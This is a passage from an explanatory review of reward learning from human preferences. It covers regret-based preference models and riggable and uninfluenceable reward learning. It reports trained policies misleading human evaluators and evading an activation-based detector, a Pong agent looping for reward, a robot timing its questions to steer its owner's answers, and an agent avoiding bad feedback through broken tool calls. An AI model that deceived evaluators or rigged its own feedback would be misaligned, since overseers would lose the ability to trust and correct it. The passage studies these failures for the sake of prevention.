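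Giving labellers unlimited time may not be enough. The task-specific reward model learned from people who judged without a time limit, but the policy trained on it still misled the evaluators. Models trained on actual correctness instead improved at the task and misled people far less, but few real tasks have an answer key.

Automatic detection did no better. A classifier that uses a model's internal activations had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it was little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' models. They hope tools that help evaluators, such as AI-written critiques, tests and debates, will work better, but note that most studies of these tools have not included errors that mislead people.

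### Judging the decision instead of the result

People may see everything and still answer a different question from the one the reward model assumes. The Bradley–Terry formula, as most systems apply it, says that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards, known as its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge how good the decisions were. Their alternative is to use regret, the same quantity that appears in the proof for reward repair:

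P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp[regret(A) − regret(B)])

Suppose an agent gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal. In clip A it takes two steps towards the goal, and in clip B it takes two steps away. Most people would surely choose A, but both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual formula predicts that they will choose each clip half the time. Clip A has no regret, while clip B has a regret of 4 because the agent wastes two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret formula therefore predicts that people will choose A 98% of the time.

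Choices based on partial return also leave out some information about the reward, however many are collected. Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't affect which of two equally long clips is chosen. But in tasks that end when the agent succeeds or fails, it can change the best policy. If the constant turns −1 per step into +1, the agent should avoid the goal for as long as possible. Knox and colleagues suggest this may partly explain why researchers often make all episodes the same length. They prove that unlimited choices based on regret, covering every possible pair of clips, always identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one.

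Online workers also gave their preferences on a delivery task in a grid world. The regret formula predicted these choices better, and the rewards it produced led to policies that fitted people's interests better. But it assumes that people can recognise the best decision when they see it, which is doubtful for a task they don't know well.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why systems that rely on the usual formula succeed even though it is wrong. It shows that fitting partial return to choices based on regret produces an estimate of the advantage, which is 0 for the best action in each situation and negative for every other. An agent that maximises the exact advantage still behaves optimally, so the mistake often does little harm.

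But estimates are not exact, and if the best actions get slightly positive values, the agent can earn unlimited reward by going round in a loop. This might explain why the agent in Ibarz and colleagues' human-labelled Pong runs sometimes missed the ball on purpose. The contractors may have been approving hitting the ball as a good decision, while the reward model learned to reward every hit. Nobody has tested this explanation.

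Besides changing the formula, developers can try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways to do this without changing what people want. Showing people each clip's partial return or regret brought their choices close to the chosen formula, but this requires already knowing the true reward. Training people to apply the formula also worked well, but for one of the formulas, their choices did not conform to it at all when they moved to a new task, perhaps because they were tired. Rewording the question is much easier, but it had a significant effect only for some formulas and settings.

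These remedies matter less for a chat assistant whose labellers compare single answers, because the formulas then give mostly the same results. They should matter more as developers collect preferences about long conversations and agents that take many steps.

### When the agent affects the answers

All of these remedies assume that the agent cannot change the feedback. Lang and colleagues, for example, leave out the case of an AI system that manages someone's savings and reports gains that don't exist. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses an agent that learns its reward while maximising it. Such an agent may steer the learning towards a reward that is easier to maximise, or avoid learning altogether.

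In an invented example, a household robot must ask its owner whether to clean the kitchen or the garage. It can earn 10 if the owner says "kitchen" and 4 if the owner says "garage". The owner says "kitchen" 90% of the time at breakfast and 50% of the time in the evening. If the robot is scored by whichever reward function the answer selects, asking at breakfast earns 9.4 on average and asking in the evening earns 7. The robot therefore maximizes its score by always asking at breakfast, whatever the owner needs. Asking on more mornings would mostly produce more "kitchen" answers.

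Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the agent's behaviour cannot change what the process is expected to conclude. The robot's process is riggable, because the expected share of "kitchen" answers depends on when it asks. A stricter condition, uninfluenceability, treats feedback purely as evidence about facts the agent does not control:

P(R given h) = Σ P(R given μ) P(μ given h)

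Here R is a possible reward, h is everything the agent has observed, and μ is a possible state of the world, including what the owner needs. The owner's answer can change the robot's estimate of μ, but getting the owner to say "kitchen" does not make the kitchen the right choice. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

One way to meet the stricter condition is to use the answer the owner would have given if the robot had followed a fixed routine, such as always asking in the evening. This requires a model of how the owner's answers depend on the robot's behaviour, which is about as hard to obtain as Lang and colleagues' model of beliefs. The support is mostly mathematical, and it shows what a safe learning process would look like but not how to build one for a chat assistant.

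Most RLHF systems already have some protection, because a policy in training maximises the current reward model's scores and gains nothing by changing what people will say in the next round. The protection is weaker when the agent's own actions determine whether it gets a bad reward at all, as with Composer's broken tool calls and clarifying questions. Cursor began counting the broken calls as failures, which is simple and does not require a model of the user, but this works only after someone has noticed which feedback is missing.
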